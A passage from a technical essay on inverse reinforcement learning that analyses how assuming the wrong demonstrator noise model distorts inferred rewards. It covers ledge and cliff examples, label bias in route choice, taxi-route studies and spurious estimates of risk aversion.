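Raising c from 10 to 1,000 changes this only from 0.69310 to 0.69315. Under the softmax, the demonstrator steps off with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at c = 10 and about 10⁻⁴³⁴ at c = 1,000. Falls are already so rare at c = 10 that making them worse has little effect.

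The penalty measures how many options are lost, regardless of how bad the fall is. If each cell has four moves and the harmless ones are equally good, the penalty is log(4/3) = 0.29 where one move is fatal, 0.69 where two are, and 1.39 where three are. A railing that removed the second action on the ledge would leave the penalty in place, even though nobody could fall any more.

For any β, if a fall loses much more than 1/β in reward, the penalty on a two-action ledge cell is 0.69/β. Halving β doubles this penalty, so if two soft-optimal demonstrators have the same true reward, the noisier one appears more averse to ledges.

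Skalse and Abate suggest that entropy regularisation can be read as caution about mistakes. The soft-optimal demonstrator's detour through the field fits this reading, but the demonstrator's indifference to the depth of the drop doesn't, because a person worried about slipping would worry more about a precipice than a kerb.

Even a hazard with infinite cost can produce a small penalty. An appendix to *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) compares the two standard models on a grid where each step costs 1, the obstacles cost infinity, and all the obstacles lie along the outer border. The two models' values differ greatly in absolute terms, but the differences between actions are similar, and both policies lead to the goal along sensible paths. The lost-options account predicts this, because every cell inside the grid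 has four usable moves and a border cell lacks just one, so the soft-optimal agent has little reason to prefer one cell to another. A test on such a grid provides little evidence about what happens when one route is narrow and the other is wide.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example of that contrast. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other to a bad state. In the good state the agent picks again, and earns 1 if its number lies between −0.1 and 0.1 but loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state it loses 1 whatever it picks. The good state is better by 2 for an agent that can hit the target. But only a tenth of the range is safe there, which lowers the good state's value to a soft-optimal agent by log 10 = 2.30 at the example's entropy weight of 1, so the agent prefers the bad state.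 The size of the loss has almost no effect on this result, and a loss of 2,000 instead of 20 would give the same preference.

Zhang and colleagues then trained agents on the task. Soft Actor-Critic, which maximises reward plus entropy, settled on actions in the middle of the range that leads to the bad state. Proximal Policy Optimization, which they used to represent methods without the entropy objective, learned to go to the good state. An analyst who fitted the non-anticipating model to a soft-optimal agent here would infer a distaste of about 2.30 for the good state. With continuous actions, such errors have no upper limit because the safe range can be arbitrarily narrow. A safe range of one thousandth would produce an error of 6.9.

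The same preference appears in less artificial tasks. Zhang and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to follow a path at high speed. When it was about to leave the path and only a narrow set of actions would bring it back, the entropy-maximising agent steered further from the path, towards states where its choice of action mattered less. When they modified the algorithm to use ordinary Q-values wherever these differed strongly from the soft ones, the agent mostly steered correctly. In three other environments, entropy helped the agent find better behaviour. These results matter for inverse reinforcement learning because engineers train soft-optimal agents, so such demonstrators exist, and they do drift away from places that demand precision.

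Lost options can also explain why an agent avoids the fall itself. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) studies agents that receive no reward and only try to keep their future paths varied. Such an agent gives almost no weight to an action if every action available afterwards leads to an absorbing state, which it can never leave. In the ledge world, suppose that a fall carries no penalty but ends the agent's choices, while the goal leads to 20 more cells with two equally good actions each. A soft-optimal agent then avoids the fall as strongly as if it carried a penalty of 20 log 2 = 13.9. The non-anticipating fit assigns a reward of 0.69 to each of those later cells, and the analyst may conclude that the demonstrator fears the pit or likes the cells beyond the goal.

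### Demonstrators who count their slips as losses

The self-consistent demonstrator does worry about falling. When an analyst fits the non-anticipating model to its behaviour, the learned reward is R − ρ. The expected regret ρ is zero in the field, and on a ledge cell it is the cost of a fall times its probability:

ρ = c / (1 + exp(βc))

The penalty peaks at 0.28/β, when a fall reduces reward by about 1.28/β, and shrinks towards zero as the reduction grows further. At β = 1 and a reduction of 10, the penalty is 0.0005.

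This demonstrator is cautious around the less dangerous hazards, so the learned reward has a noticeable penalty for walking beside a low step and none for walking beside a precipice. A self-consistent demonstrator almost never takes a fatal step and knows this, so they see no reason to take a longer route to avoid the precipice.

If the analyst instead assumes the soft-optimal model, they mistake the self-consistent demonstrator's ledge-walking for a preference for ledges, as they did with the non-anticipating demonstrator. The self-consistent demonstrator's policy has an entropy of log 2 (about 0.69) in a field cell and almost zero beside a deep drop, so the analyst again subtracts 0.69 per field cell.

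Caution grows with the depth of the drop only under a different kind of noise, in which the chance of a slip doesn't fall as the drop gets deeper. Many physical slips are roughly like this. A wet stone is as slippery above a deep drop as above a shallow one, although a walker may tread more carefully above the deep one.

In *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018) analyse an agent that plans for such slips. At each step, the agent takes its chosen action with probability 1 − α, and a fixed random policy acts instead with probability α. (Their α is unrelated to the entropy weight.) Under the agent's best plan, the value of a state is 1 − α times the value of its best action plus α times the average value of the random policy's actions. They also define L(s), the loss from letting the random policy act once in state s and then acting optimally.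 This loss is large where a slip can't be undone, as in their example of falling off a cliff.

To a first approximation, the agent applies a penalty of αL(s) to each visit to state s. Shani and colleagues prove that, with exact values, planning for slips and then making them lowers the agent's value by at most α max L(s)/(1 − γ). If one action in ten is random on the two-action ledge, the chance of stepping off is 5% per cell, and the penalty is 0.05c. The next table compares this penalty with those the analyst infers from the two softmax demonstrators under the non-anticipating model, for a single ledge cell and β = 1.

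| Cost of a fall | Soft-optimal | Self-consistent | One action in ten random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 0 | 50 |

When the penalty for a fall is around 10, an analyst could easily confuse the soft-optimal demonstrator with the one that slips at random, because both cross the field. The one that slips at random does so because three ledge cells carry an expected fall penalty of 1.43, while the field carries a penalty of only 1. When the penalty for a fall is 1,000, the demonstrator that slips at random would accept a penalty of more than 140 to avoid the ledge, but the soft-optimal one would still accept only 2.08.

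### Cliff walking

A well-known example of caution about one's own noise comes from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. Its section *Q-learning* describes a gridworld with a cliff along one edge, between the start and the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Two learning algorithms are trained on this task with the same noise: the agent moves at random 10% of the time and otherwise makes the move that looks best.

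Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, so it learns Q*. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next, random or not. Q-learning learns to walk along the edge, which is the best route for an agent that never acts randomly, but this agent does and sometimes falls off. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward during training.

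The size of the expected penalty on edge cells explains the detour. The agent moves at random 10% of the time, with all four moves equally likely, so it steps off an edge cell about 2.5% of the time. Each fall has a penalty of 100, so the expected penalty is about 2.5 per edge cell, not counting the walk back from the start. Keeping one row further away adds two steps to the whole journey, one up and one down, and their combined penalty is smaller than the expected penalty for a single edge cell. If the penalty for a fall were 1,000, the expected penalty would be about 25 per edge cell.

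Two surveys describe the same difference between Sarsa and Q-learning. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), where 30% of moves are random, the Sarsa agent keeps a "safe distance" from the drop while the Q-learning agent walks beside it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that Sarsa's values converge to those of the noisy policy only if the noise stays fixed. If the random moves decrease to zero slowly enough for the agent to keep trying every action, Sarsa also converges to Q* and no longer keeps its distance from the drop.

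A soft-optimal learner also keeps away from the cliff, so avoidance alone doesn't show that an agent takes its own falls into account. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, compared Q-learning, an averaging variant of Sarsa and their own G-learning on a similar cliff where a fall carried a penalty of 5. G-learning values a state by the log-sum-exp minus the log of the number of actions, so acting at random carries no penalty and ruling out an action has an "information cost". At β = 1, the penalty is zero for a field cell and 0.69 for a ledge cell beside a deep drop, which is the penalty form of the error found above. G-learning avoided the cliff even better than the Sarsa variant. Fox and colleagues explain that an agent near the edge has to rule out downward moves, whereas one far from it can act randomly with little penalty.

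That explanation is incomplete at the noise levels they used. They raised β gradually, to 0.25 by the end of the 250,000 steps they plot. In a cell with three equally good moves and one fall that costs 5, ignoring the return to the start, the soft-optimal penalty at β = 0.25 is 0.79, of which 0.44 is the expected cost of falling and 0.35 is the information cost. The cost of the fall is too small relative to 1/β for the softmax to exclude it. Lost options account for nearly all of the penalty only when β times the cost is large, as in the ledge world. The 0.79 penalty is still well above the expected cost of 0.125 for an agent that makes 10% of its moves at random, which fits the finding that G-learning kept further away.

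Sarsa and the soft-optimal agent are easy to confuse because both avoid cliffs, but their policies differ. Sarsa's update contains only the reward and the value of the next action, with no entropy term, so with softmax choices a stable solution is the self-consistent policy, not the maximum entropy policy. In the ledge world, the maximum entropy agent takes the field 75% of the time and the self-consistent agent 27%. The appendix to *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* correctly states that Q-learning yields the policy of the non-anticipating model, but it mistakenly states that Sarsa with softmax choices yields the maximum entropy policy.

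Sarsa with softmax choices may also never reach a stable solution. *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which its estimates never settle, with two actions in one state and a single terminal state. *Optimal Value Inference for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a self-consistent solution exists in a setting where the agent maximises its average reward, but this doesn't guarantee that a learner will find it. The problem doesn't arise for the ledge and the field because their task has a last step.

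Sarsa plans as if each edge cell carried a penalty of 2.5, but an analyst watching it would infer that penalty only approximately. The error formula assumes that the demonstrator's choices follow a softmax, and random slips at a fixed rate don't. On the two-action ledge, a demonstrator that moves at random 10% of the time steps off 5% of the time. From this frequency, an analyst who assumes a softmax with β = 1 infers a fall penalty of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, whether the true penalty is 10 or 1,000. The analyst thus badly underestimates the fall penalty, and has to explain long detours around the drop by assigning penalties to the cells beside it.

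## Distorted preferences between paths

The ledge and the field differed in danger, but the error depended mainly on how many good actions each cell offered. The error therefore also distorts comparisons between perfectly safe routes, and it can reverse the analyst's ranking of two routes that are close in value.

### The corridor and the junction

An agent can enter a corridor or walk to a junction. In the corridor, one action leads to the goal and the other gives a reward of −10. At the junction, two equally good actions lead to the goal. The three good paths have the same length and each have a total reward of zero, β is 1, and there is no discounting. The demonstrators split among the paths roughly as follows.

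| Demonstrator | Corridor path | One junction path | Other junction path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Non-anticipating | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Self-consistent | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The soft-optimal demonstrator values the junction at log 2 = 0.69 and the corridor at almost zero, so it chooses the junction two-thirds of the time. The non-anticipating demonstrator values both at zero and is indifferent between them. The self-consistent demonstrator expects to lose almost nothing in either place, so here it behaves almost the same as the non-anticipating one.

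If the demonstrator chooses the junction two times in three, an analyst who assumes the non-anticipating model must infer that it has 0.69 more reward than the corridor. An analyst who assumes the soft-optimal model expects that two-thirds share when the routes are equally good. If the demonstrator chooses the junction only half the time, this second analyst infers that it has 0.69 less reward than the corridor.

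Neither mistake causes harm when the routes are equally good. Now suppose one is better by 0.5, with the extra reward received on entering the corridor or the junction.

| | Soft-optimal demonstrator, corridor better by 0.5 | Non-anticipating demonstrator, junction better by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the junction | 55% | 62% |
| Takes the corridor path | 45% | 38% |
| Takes each junction path | 27% | 31% |
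| Model the analyst assumes | Non-anticipating | Soft-optimal |
| Junction's inferred advantage | +0.19 | −0.19 |

In both cases the analyst ranks the routes in the wrong order, and an agent that optimises the learned reward loses 0.5. With the soft-optimal demonstrator, the agent takes the worse route, as the demonstrator usually did. Skalse and Abate's robustness theorem for the non-anticipating model excludes such cases by requiring the most likely action to be optimal. With the non-anticipating demonstrator, the agent takes the worse route even though the demonstrator usually took the better one, which the asymmetry between the two mistakes allows.

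A reversal occurs whenever the true difference is smaller than 0.69/β and favours the route that the mistake undervalues. If the junction had n equally good actions, the limit would be log(n)/β.

### Weighing whole paths or dividing at forks

The one-third shares follow from a general property of the soft-optimal model. If every action has a certain outcome and there is no discounting, the probability of an action that leads from s to s′ is

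π(a | s) = exp(β(R(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)))

To get the probability of a whole path, multiply these probabilities along it. Each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. With the goal worth zero, what remains is

P(path) = exp(β × (total reward − V(start)))

Every path from the same start has the same V(start), so a path's probability depends only on its total reward. The demonstrator behaves as if it applied one softmax to the total rewards of all these paths.

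For the non-anticipating model, the log-sum-exp that normalises each choice exceeds the maximum by h(s). The maxima cancel along the path as before, but the h terms do not:

P(path) = exp(β × (total reward − Σ h(s) − V*(start)))

where the sum runs over the states in which the agent chooses. It is as though each fork charged a toll of h(s). In the example, the corridor path pays log 2 once, at the start, and has a probability of 1/2. Each junction path pays it twice and has a probability of 1/4.

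These formulas imply that a soft-optimal fit ranks paths by how often the demonstrator took them, whereas a non-anticipating fit favours the most frequent action at every step. In both columns of the table above, the corridor path is the most frequent single path, but the most frequent first step leads to the junction. The soft-optimal fit therefore favours the corridor path for both demonstrators, while the non-anticipating fit favours a path through the junction.

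The disagreement grows with the number of forks. Suppose a driver crosses a town of five blocks by five, from one corner to the opposite corner, and every move brings the driver one block closer to the goal. The 252 possible routes are equally long, so a soft-optimal driver takes each with probability 1/252. A non-anticipating driver chooses each direction with probability 1/2 at every crossing where both are open. A route around the outside has five such crossings and a zigzag through the middle has nine, so their probabilities are 1/32 and 1/512.

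Neither driver has any preference between the outside route and the zigzag. An analyst who fits the soft-optimal model to the non-anticipating driver nevertheless concludes that the outside route is better by log 16 = 2.77. Fitting the non-anticipating model to the soft-optimal driver makes the zigzag look better by 3.26.

### Label bias

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used the same kind of example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to argue against the non-anticipating model, which they call action-based. Three equally rewarding paths lead from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. Their own model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-based model gives the separate path 50% and the other two 25% each, and its probabilities change on the return trip from B to A, although the roads are the same.

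They call this label bias, a term from work on sequence labelling. Under an action-based model, a path competes for probability only with the paths still available at each fork, not with those that branched off earlier. Paths through areas with many branches therefore get less probability than equally good paths elsewhere, and the best path may not be the most probable. In the table, the non-anticipating demonstrator takes each junction path less often than the corridor path, although each junction path is better by 0.5. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL*, from 2020, repeats the argument as a reason to abandon the action-based model in a method that groups demonstrations by the reward behind them.

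The path-based model of 2008 and the later causal-entropy model coincide when actions have deterministic outcomes, as Gleave and Toyer explain, so on a road map the argument is a defence of the soft-optimal model. It assumes that equally good paths should be equally likely. That is natural for someone who compares complete routes and picks one, but there is no reason for it to hold for a walker who decides at each corner. The soft-optimal model also has the corresponding defect for single steps, because the best first step may not be the most probable one. In the table, the soft-optimal demonstrator heads for the junction 55% of the time when the corridor is better.

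Ziebart and colleagues also object to the action-based model on computational grounds. Fitting it can end at a reward that is only locally the best fit, whereas fitting their path-based model is a convex problem when outcomes are deterministic and the reward is linear in the features, so any local optimum is also global. This is a good reason to prefer the path-based model as a tool, but it is not evidence about how drivers choose.

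### Actions that differ only in name

Because the soft-optimal model counts paths, its predictions depend on what the analyst treats as a separate action. Suppose the analyst splits the corridor's good action into "keep left" and "keep right", which lead to the same place with the same reward. Under the model, the corridor's value rises from 0 to 0.69, and the probability that the demonstrator enters it rises from a third to a half. With ten such variants, the probability is 83%.

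Under the non-anticipating model, the split has no effect on the choice at the start, because the maximum of two equal values is the same as either. A duplicate still affects the choice made where it occurs, so if the start has two identical doors into the corridor, the corridor's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Under the soft-optimal model, a duplicate also changes choices upstream of it.

This means that an analyst with the right model can also make the same error if the demonstrator divides up its options differently. Suppose a soft-optimal demonstrator sees the two junction actions as one and doesn't care which of them happens. It values the junction at zero and goes there half the time. An analyst who correctly assumes the soft-optimal model but lists two actions deducts 0.69 from the junction's reward.

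On the taste-shock reading, whether a duplicate action should matter depends on a fact about the shocks, since the extra 0.69 is justified only if the two actions have independent ones. "Keep left" and "keep right" would presumably share nearly all of their shocks.

The problem is worse when roads loop back on themselves. For example, a roundabout might have an exit with a reward of 0 and two ways of going round again, each with a reward of −0.5. At β = 1, the soft-optimal agent gains more from having two ways round than it loses by taking one, so its value there is infinite. The value is finite only if the reward for each loop is below −log 2. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem when they fitted the model to real roads in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. Training became unstable when the rewards were too close to zero, and they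 prove that the fit breaks down when the number of paths grows with length faster than the probability of each path shrinks. The non-anticipating model doesn't have this problem, because a pointless loop never raises the maximum.

### Overlapping routes in transport research

Transport economists have worked on the same problem for decades. Their recursive logit model describes a traveller who chooses one road link at a time, based on the link's utility plus the expected value of the best continuation. With independent Gumbel shocks, this is the soft-optimal model applied to a road network.

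Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020), in *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, examine nearly the same three-path network as Ziebart and colleagues and reach the opposite conclusion. In their version, two routes share a link that costs 1.9 and then split onto separate final links that cost 0.1 each, while the third route is a single link that costs 2. Logit assigns each route a probability of 1/3. They call that result "unrealistic" and consider 1/2 for the single-link route and 1/4 for each of the other two more appropriate.

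They trace the problem to a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that under logit the relative odds of two routes don't depend on which other routes exist. In the classic example, a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, logit predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time, though one would expect the two buses to split the old bus trips.

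Knies and colleagues' preference for probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 is persuasive in the road example because the two overlapping routes share 95% of their cost. If those routes instead shared a link that cost 0.1 and then ran separately at a cost of 1.9 each, they would ordinarily count as distinct, and 1/3 for each of the three routes would look reasonable. The non-anticipating model gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in both cases, so it happens to match the preferred answer in the road example without measuring overlap.

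Several corrections keep the recursive structure. The link-size method of Fosgerau and colleagues penalises links with high predicted traffic, which it uses as a sign of overlap. The nested recursive logit of Mai and colleagues lets the size of the shocks vary between links, so the values of overlapping routes can be correlated. Knies and colleagues subtract κ log n from the value of a place with n outgoing links, where κ measures the traveller's aversion to choice. They call the traveller in ordinary recursive logit, where κ = 0, "choice-loving". At κ = 1, their model gives path probabilities of exactly 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

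When all n links are equally good, the penalty at κ = 1 equals h, so the result matches the non-anticipating model. The two differ when some links are bad. In the corridor-and-junction world, the corridor also has two actions, so the penalty subtracts 0.69 from both places and the demonstrator still goes to the junction two-thirds of the time. Deleting the corridor's bad action, which the demonstrator almost never takes, would lower that share to a half. Choice aversion thus removes the reward for extra good options but penalizes listing bad ones.

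A penalty on choice can also make closing a link draw traffic towards the junction that lost it. In another example with κ = 1, Knies and colleagues remove one of three links at a junction, and the routes through a different junction lose 8% of their traffic because having fewer options makes the first junction more attractive. Plain recursive logit can't produce this result, but the self-consistent model can do so without an extra parameter, because in that model removing an inferior action raises a state's value.

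Knies and colleagues also estimate κ from GPS records of real trips and report that travellers are averse to choice. If so, the plain soft-optimal model overvalues forks for these travellers. But a place with many outgoing links is usually a busy intersection, where people wait, turn and give way. A positive κ may therefore reflect a real dislike of intersections, which is hard to separate from the way travellers value future choices using route data alone.

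### The taxi-route comparison

Ziebart and colleagues compared the two models on real drivers in the same 2008 paper. They collected GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles, and divided them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, they fitted the models to a fifth of the remainder and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, with the same weights for all drivers and destinations.

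Each model predicted a trip's route from its origin and destination. In the results below, the path-based model is the soft-optimal one, and the action-based model is the non-anticipating one.

| Model | Distance matched | Trips matched at least 90% | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, likeliest route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
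| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path-based | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Maximum margin planning, an earlier method, looks for a reward under which the demonstrated routes clearly beat the alternatives. The path-based model did best on every measure, with a reported advantage that was statistically significant. The two action-based rows use the same learned reward but differ because, under that model, the most likely route need not have the highest reward. This effect, which is label bias in the strict sense, accounts for only 0.44 percentage points of matched distance. The remaining 1.05-point gap to the path-based model comes from a difference between the learned rewards.

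The log probabilities look more decisive, but the two models' figures may not be comparable. A difference of 1.06 makes the average trip about 2.9 times as probable under the path-based model. However, that model was restricted to a class of "reasonably good" paths, which raises the probability of each path in the class, and the paper doesn't say whether the action-based model had the same restriction. The paper is also inconsistent about whether these figures refer to the training trips or the withheld ones.

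If the reward could take any value in every state, both models would have fitted the choices on any one trip's map perfectly. They could differ here because 22 shared weights can't absorb h, which changes with the destination as different crossings become real choices. The experiment shows that the path-based model predicted these drivers somewhat better with these features, but a richer set of features might have changed the result. A follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, reports 82.6% of distance matched after adding the time of day, accidents, construction and congestion, which is a larger gain than the one from changing the noise model.

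The experiment can't show which model recovered the drivers' true preferences, because nobody measured those preferences independently. Route matching is also a biased test, because a soft-optimal fit with a flexible reward ranks the most frequent path first, and no other prediction can match more trips exactly. In the corridor-and-junction world, when the demonstrator is non-anticipating and the junction is better by 0.5, the soft-optimal fit wrongly ranks the corridor first but matches 38% of trips, while the correct fit ranks a junction path first and matches 31%.

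One of the learned weights is ambiguous in this way. The path-based fit included a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. Drivers may well dislike such routes, but short segments also mean frequent intersections, and a soft-optimal fit to drivers who do not anticipate their own noise would penalise intersections even if the drivers had no such dislike.

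Barnes and colleagues later compared the same two models on much more data, and their results don't confirm the 2008 ranking. They used car and two-wheeler trips in nine metropolitan areas, with four kinds of reward function, and counted how often the best route under the learned reward exactly matched the real trip. The two models' match rates never differed by more than 0.73 percentage points, and the non-anticipating model had the higher rate in five of the eight comparisons. For cars with a linear reward, the setting closest to the taxi study, the non-anticipating model also gave the real trips a higher average log probability (−3.93 against −4.44).

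Barnes and colleagues got slightly better results from a compromise in which the traveller values its options softly for a limited number of steps and assumes the best route from there on. With one step, this is the non-anticipating model, and with infinitely many, it is the soft-optimal one. Ten steps worked best of the horizons they tested. They suggest that people may consider all paths within some horizon and approximate beyond it, but the compromise beat the next-best model by only about 0.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence for that account of human planning.

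## Risk-neutral behaviour read as risk aversion

On a map where every outcome is certain, the wrong noise model distorts what the analyst infers about places and paths. When one option is a gamble, the wrong noise model can also make a risk-neutral demonstrator appear risk-averse. Skalse and Abate note that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes a risk-neutral demonstrator although people often aren't risk-neutral, and that Singh and colleagues analysed risk-sensitive demonstrators in 2018 for this reason. Analysts therefore have good reason to include a risk parameter, but that parameter can also compensate for an error in the noise model.

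### Measuring risk aversion

A risk-neutral agent cares only about a gamble's average payoff, while a risk-averse agent prefers a sure payoff to a gamble with the same average. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure payoff that the agent likes as much as the gamble. If a gamble pays 2 or 0 with equal probability, its certainty equivalent is 1 for a risk-neutral agent, less than 1 for a risk-averse one and more than 1 for a risk-seeking one.

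Constant absolute risk aversion describes the agent's attitude with a single coefficient, ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the expected regret, ρ(s).) The agent maximises the expected value of the utility function (1 − exp(−ρx))/ρ, so the certainty equivalent of a random payoff X is

CE = −(1/ρ) log E[exp(−ρX)]

For the even chance of 2 or 0, this gives 0.57 when ρ = 1 and 1.43 when ρ = −1, and it approaches 1 as ρ approaches zero. The aversion is "constant" because adding 10 to both payoffs adds 10 to the certainty equivalent, so the agent's wealth doesn't affect which gambles it accepts.

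### A gamble that leaves fewer options

Let β = 1, with no discounting. A safe move gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state with four actions that each give 0. A gamble gives 2.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, and either way leads to a state with one action that gives 0 and three that give −10. A risk-neutral agent that never errs always takes the gamble, because it gets 0.5 more on average by doing so.

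A risk-neutral, soft-optimal demonstrator values the safe move at log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the gamble at 0.50, so it chooses the safe move 71% of the time, compared with 38% for a risk-neutral demonstrator that does not anticipate its own noise.

Suppose the analyst watches the soft-optimal demonstrator and assumes the non-anticipating model. If the reward could take any value, the analyst would add 1.39 to the safe state, as the error formula requires. Suppose instead that the analyst takes the payoffs as given, applies the softmax to certainty equivalents and lets only ρ vary. The log odds in favour of safety are 0.89, so the gamble must have a certainty equivalent of −0.89. Its payoffs lie 2 above and 2 below their average of 0.5, which gives

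CE = 0.5 − (1/ρ) log cosh(2ρ)

where cosh(2ρ) is the average of exp(2ρ) and exp(−2ρ). This equals −0.89 at ρ = 1.11. Nothing is uncertain after the first move, so ρ has no effect on the later choices and the wrong model fits the whole policy exactly.

An agent that optimises these inferred preferences always chooses the safe option here and loses 0.5 on average. It can do much worse elsewhere, because ρ applies to every gamble, whereas a bonus of 1.39 applies to one state. With ρ = 1.11, the agent rejects any even gamble that could lose more than 0.62, however large the prize. It would turn down an even chance of winning a million or losing 1, which the demonstrator would value at about half a million.

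In the reverse case, the demonstrator is non-anticipating and the analyst assumes the soft-optimal model. The analyst values the safe move at 1.39, but the demonstrator plays safe only 38% of the time. To explain this, the analyst must infer that the gamble's certainty equivalent is 1.89, which requires ρ = −1.11. An agent that optimises these preferences takes the gamble, which happens to be correct here, but it would also accept an even chance of winning 1 or losing a million.

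The size of the error depends on how many good actions follow the safe move. The next table shows what the analyst, using the non-anticipating model, infers from a soft-optimal demonstrator.

| Good actions after the safe move | Plays safe | Inferred ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0 |
| 2 | 55% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.70 |
| 4 | 71% | 1.11 |
| 6 | 78% | 3.33 |
| 7 | 81% | 12.8 |
| 8 | 83% | No value fits |

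The estimate grows so fast because a certainty equivalent can't fall below the gamble's worst payoff, −1.5, so under the assumed model even an infinitely risk-averse agent would play safe only 82% of the time. A very high estimate of ρ, or one that keeps growing as the fit improves, may therefore be a sign that the noise model is wrong.

### Where the options lie

The soft-optimal demonstrator looks risk-averse only because the safe branch offers more choices of nearly equal value. If the branches swap their later states, so that four good actions follow the gamble and only one follows the safe move, the same demonstrator chooses the safe move 13% of the time and the analyst infers ρ = −1.11. The reverse mistake also changes sign, so the non-anticipating demonstrator now looks risk-averse. If both branches offer the same choices, the bonuses cancel and the estimate of ρ is correct.

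If the gamble's two outcomes lead to different numbers of options, the gamble's bonus is the average over both outcomes. Suppose four good actions follow a win, one follows a loss and four follow the safe move. The gamble's bonus is then 0.69, half the safe move's, and the inferred ρ falls from 1.11 to 0.38.

Safe branches often have more options, since hazards tend to rule actions out, but there are many exceptions. A costly degree is a gamble that may open many careers, while a secure job may leave few choices to make. An analyst who assumed the non-anticipating model would interpret a soft-optimal student's preference for the degree as a taste for risk.

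A demonstrator that accounts for the losses from its own slips has a real reason to avoid the gamble. If one in ten of its moves is random, it takes a −10 action after the gamble 7.5% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.75. That exceeds the gamble's advantage of 0.5, so this agent is right to play safe. As on the ledge, the self-consistent demonstrator is most cautious when mistakes are moderately bad, here when the bad actions give about −1.6. It then expects to lose 0.60, plays safe 53% of the time and appears to have ρ = 0.32. But neither demonstrator is risk-averse, since both would take the gamble more often than not if only harmless actions followed it.

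### Robustness to an opponent

The soft-optimal demonstrator's preference for options may itself be a form of prudence. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) make this idea precise in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. They imagine an opponent who sees the agent's policy and then changes the rewards within a permitted set. They prove that, for a suitable set, the lowest total reward the opponent can leave the agent equals the agent's expected reward plus its policy's entropy.

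At β = 1, the opponent's best choice is to replace the reward r for action a with r − log π(a | s). In the safe state, the demonstrator takes each of the four actions a quarter of the time, so the opponent has to add log 4 ≈ 1.39 to each reward. After the gamble, the demonstrator almost always takes the one good action, so the opponent can add almost nothing to its reward. Against this opponent, the safe state is therefore better by log 4.

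The opponent, however, exploits predictable behaviour and is unrelated to the gamble's randomness. If the payoffs widen to 4.5 and −3.5, the average is still 0.5 and the soft-optimal demonstrator still plays safe 71% of the time, whereas an agent with ρ = 1.11 would play safe 95% of the time. Refitting ρ to the same demonstrator's choices on the wider gamble would give 0.19.

A second theorem covers changes in the transition probabilities, but its guarantee applies to a different reward from the one the agent maximises. To do well on a positive reward r under disturbed transitions, the agent should maximise entropy plus a "pessimistic" reward, which is (log r)/T plus the entropy of the next state, where T is the number of steps. The logarithm introduces risk aversion because it makes large payoffs count for less, but this comes from the designer's choice of reward, not from the agent's randomness.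 The next-state term favours random transitions, and in the gridworld it would add log 2 = 0.69 to the gamble and nothing to the safe move. Eysenbach and Levine say that the method isn't robust with respect to the reward it is trained on, so their theorem gives no reason to read the 71% as caution about the gamble.

Their experiments do show a practical benefit from varied behaviour. In one, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal and then met an obstacle that was absent during training. The entropy-maximising policy used many routes and often got past the obstacle, while the policy trained without maximising entropy almost always hit it. In another, the robot had to insert a peg in a hole, and the researchers searched for the most damaging shift in the hole's position. Both policies coped with small shifts, only the entropy-maximising one with shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and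 neither with larger ones. When the researchers pushed the puck off course in the first task, only the policy with the largest entropy weight withstood the bigger disturbances.

Alternatives are therefore valuable if actions may stop working, but unlike the entropy bonus, their value depends on the size of the loss they help avoid. Suppose each good action fails independently 10% of the time. The agent sees which ones work before it chooses, and loses 10 units of reward if none do. Its expected loss is 1 with one good action and 0.001 with four, so the three extra actions are worth about 1. If the loss is 100 instead, they are worth about 10. The soft-optimal demonstrator values them at 1.39 in both cases.

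A good soft-optimal fit can't show what a demonstrator is guarding against. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any set of possible rewards, there is a reward whose soft-optimal policy has the best worst case over that set. That reward is the log of the policy, the same reward that explains any soft-optimal data. The fit would be equally good for a demonstrator preparing for an opponent and for one that simply likes variety.

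### Noise in economists' estimates of risk aversion

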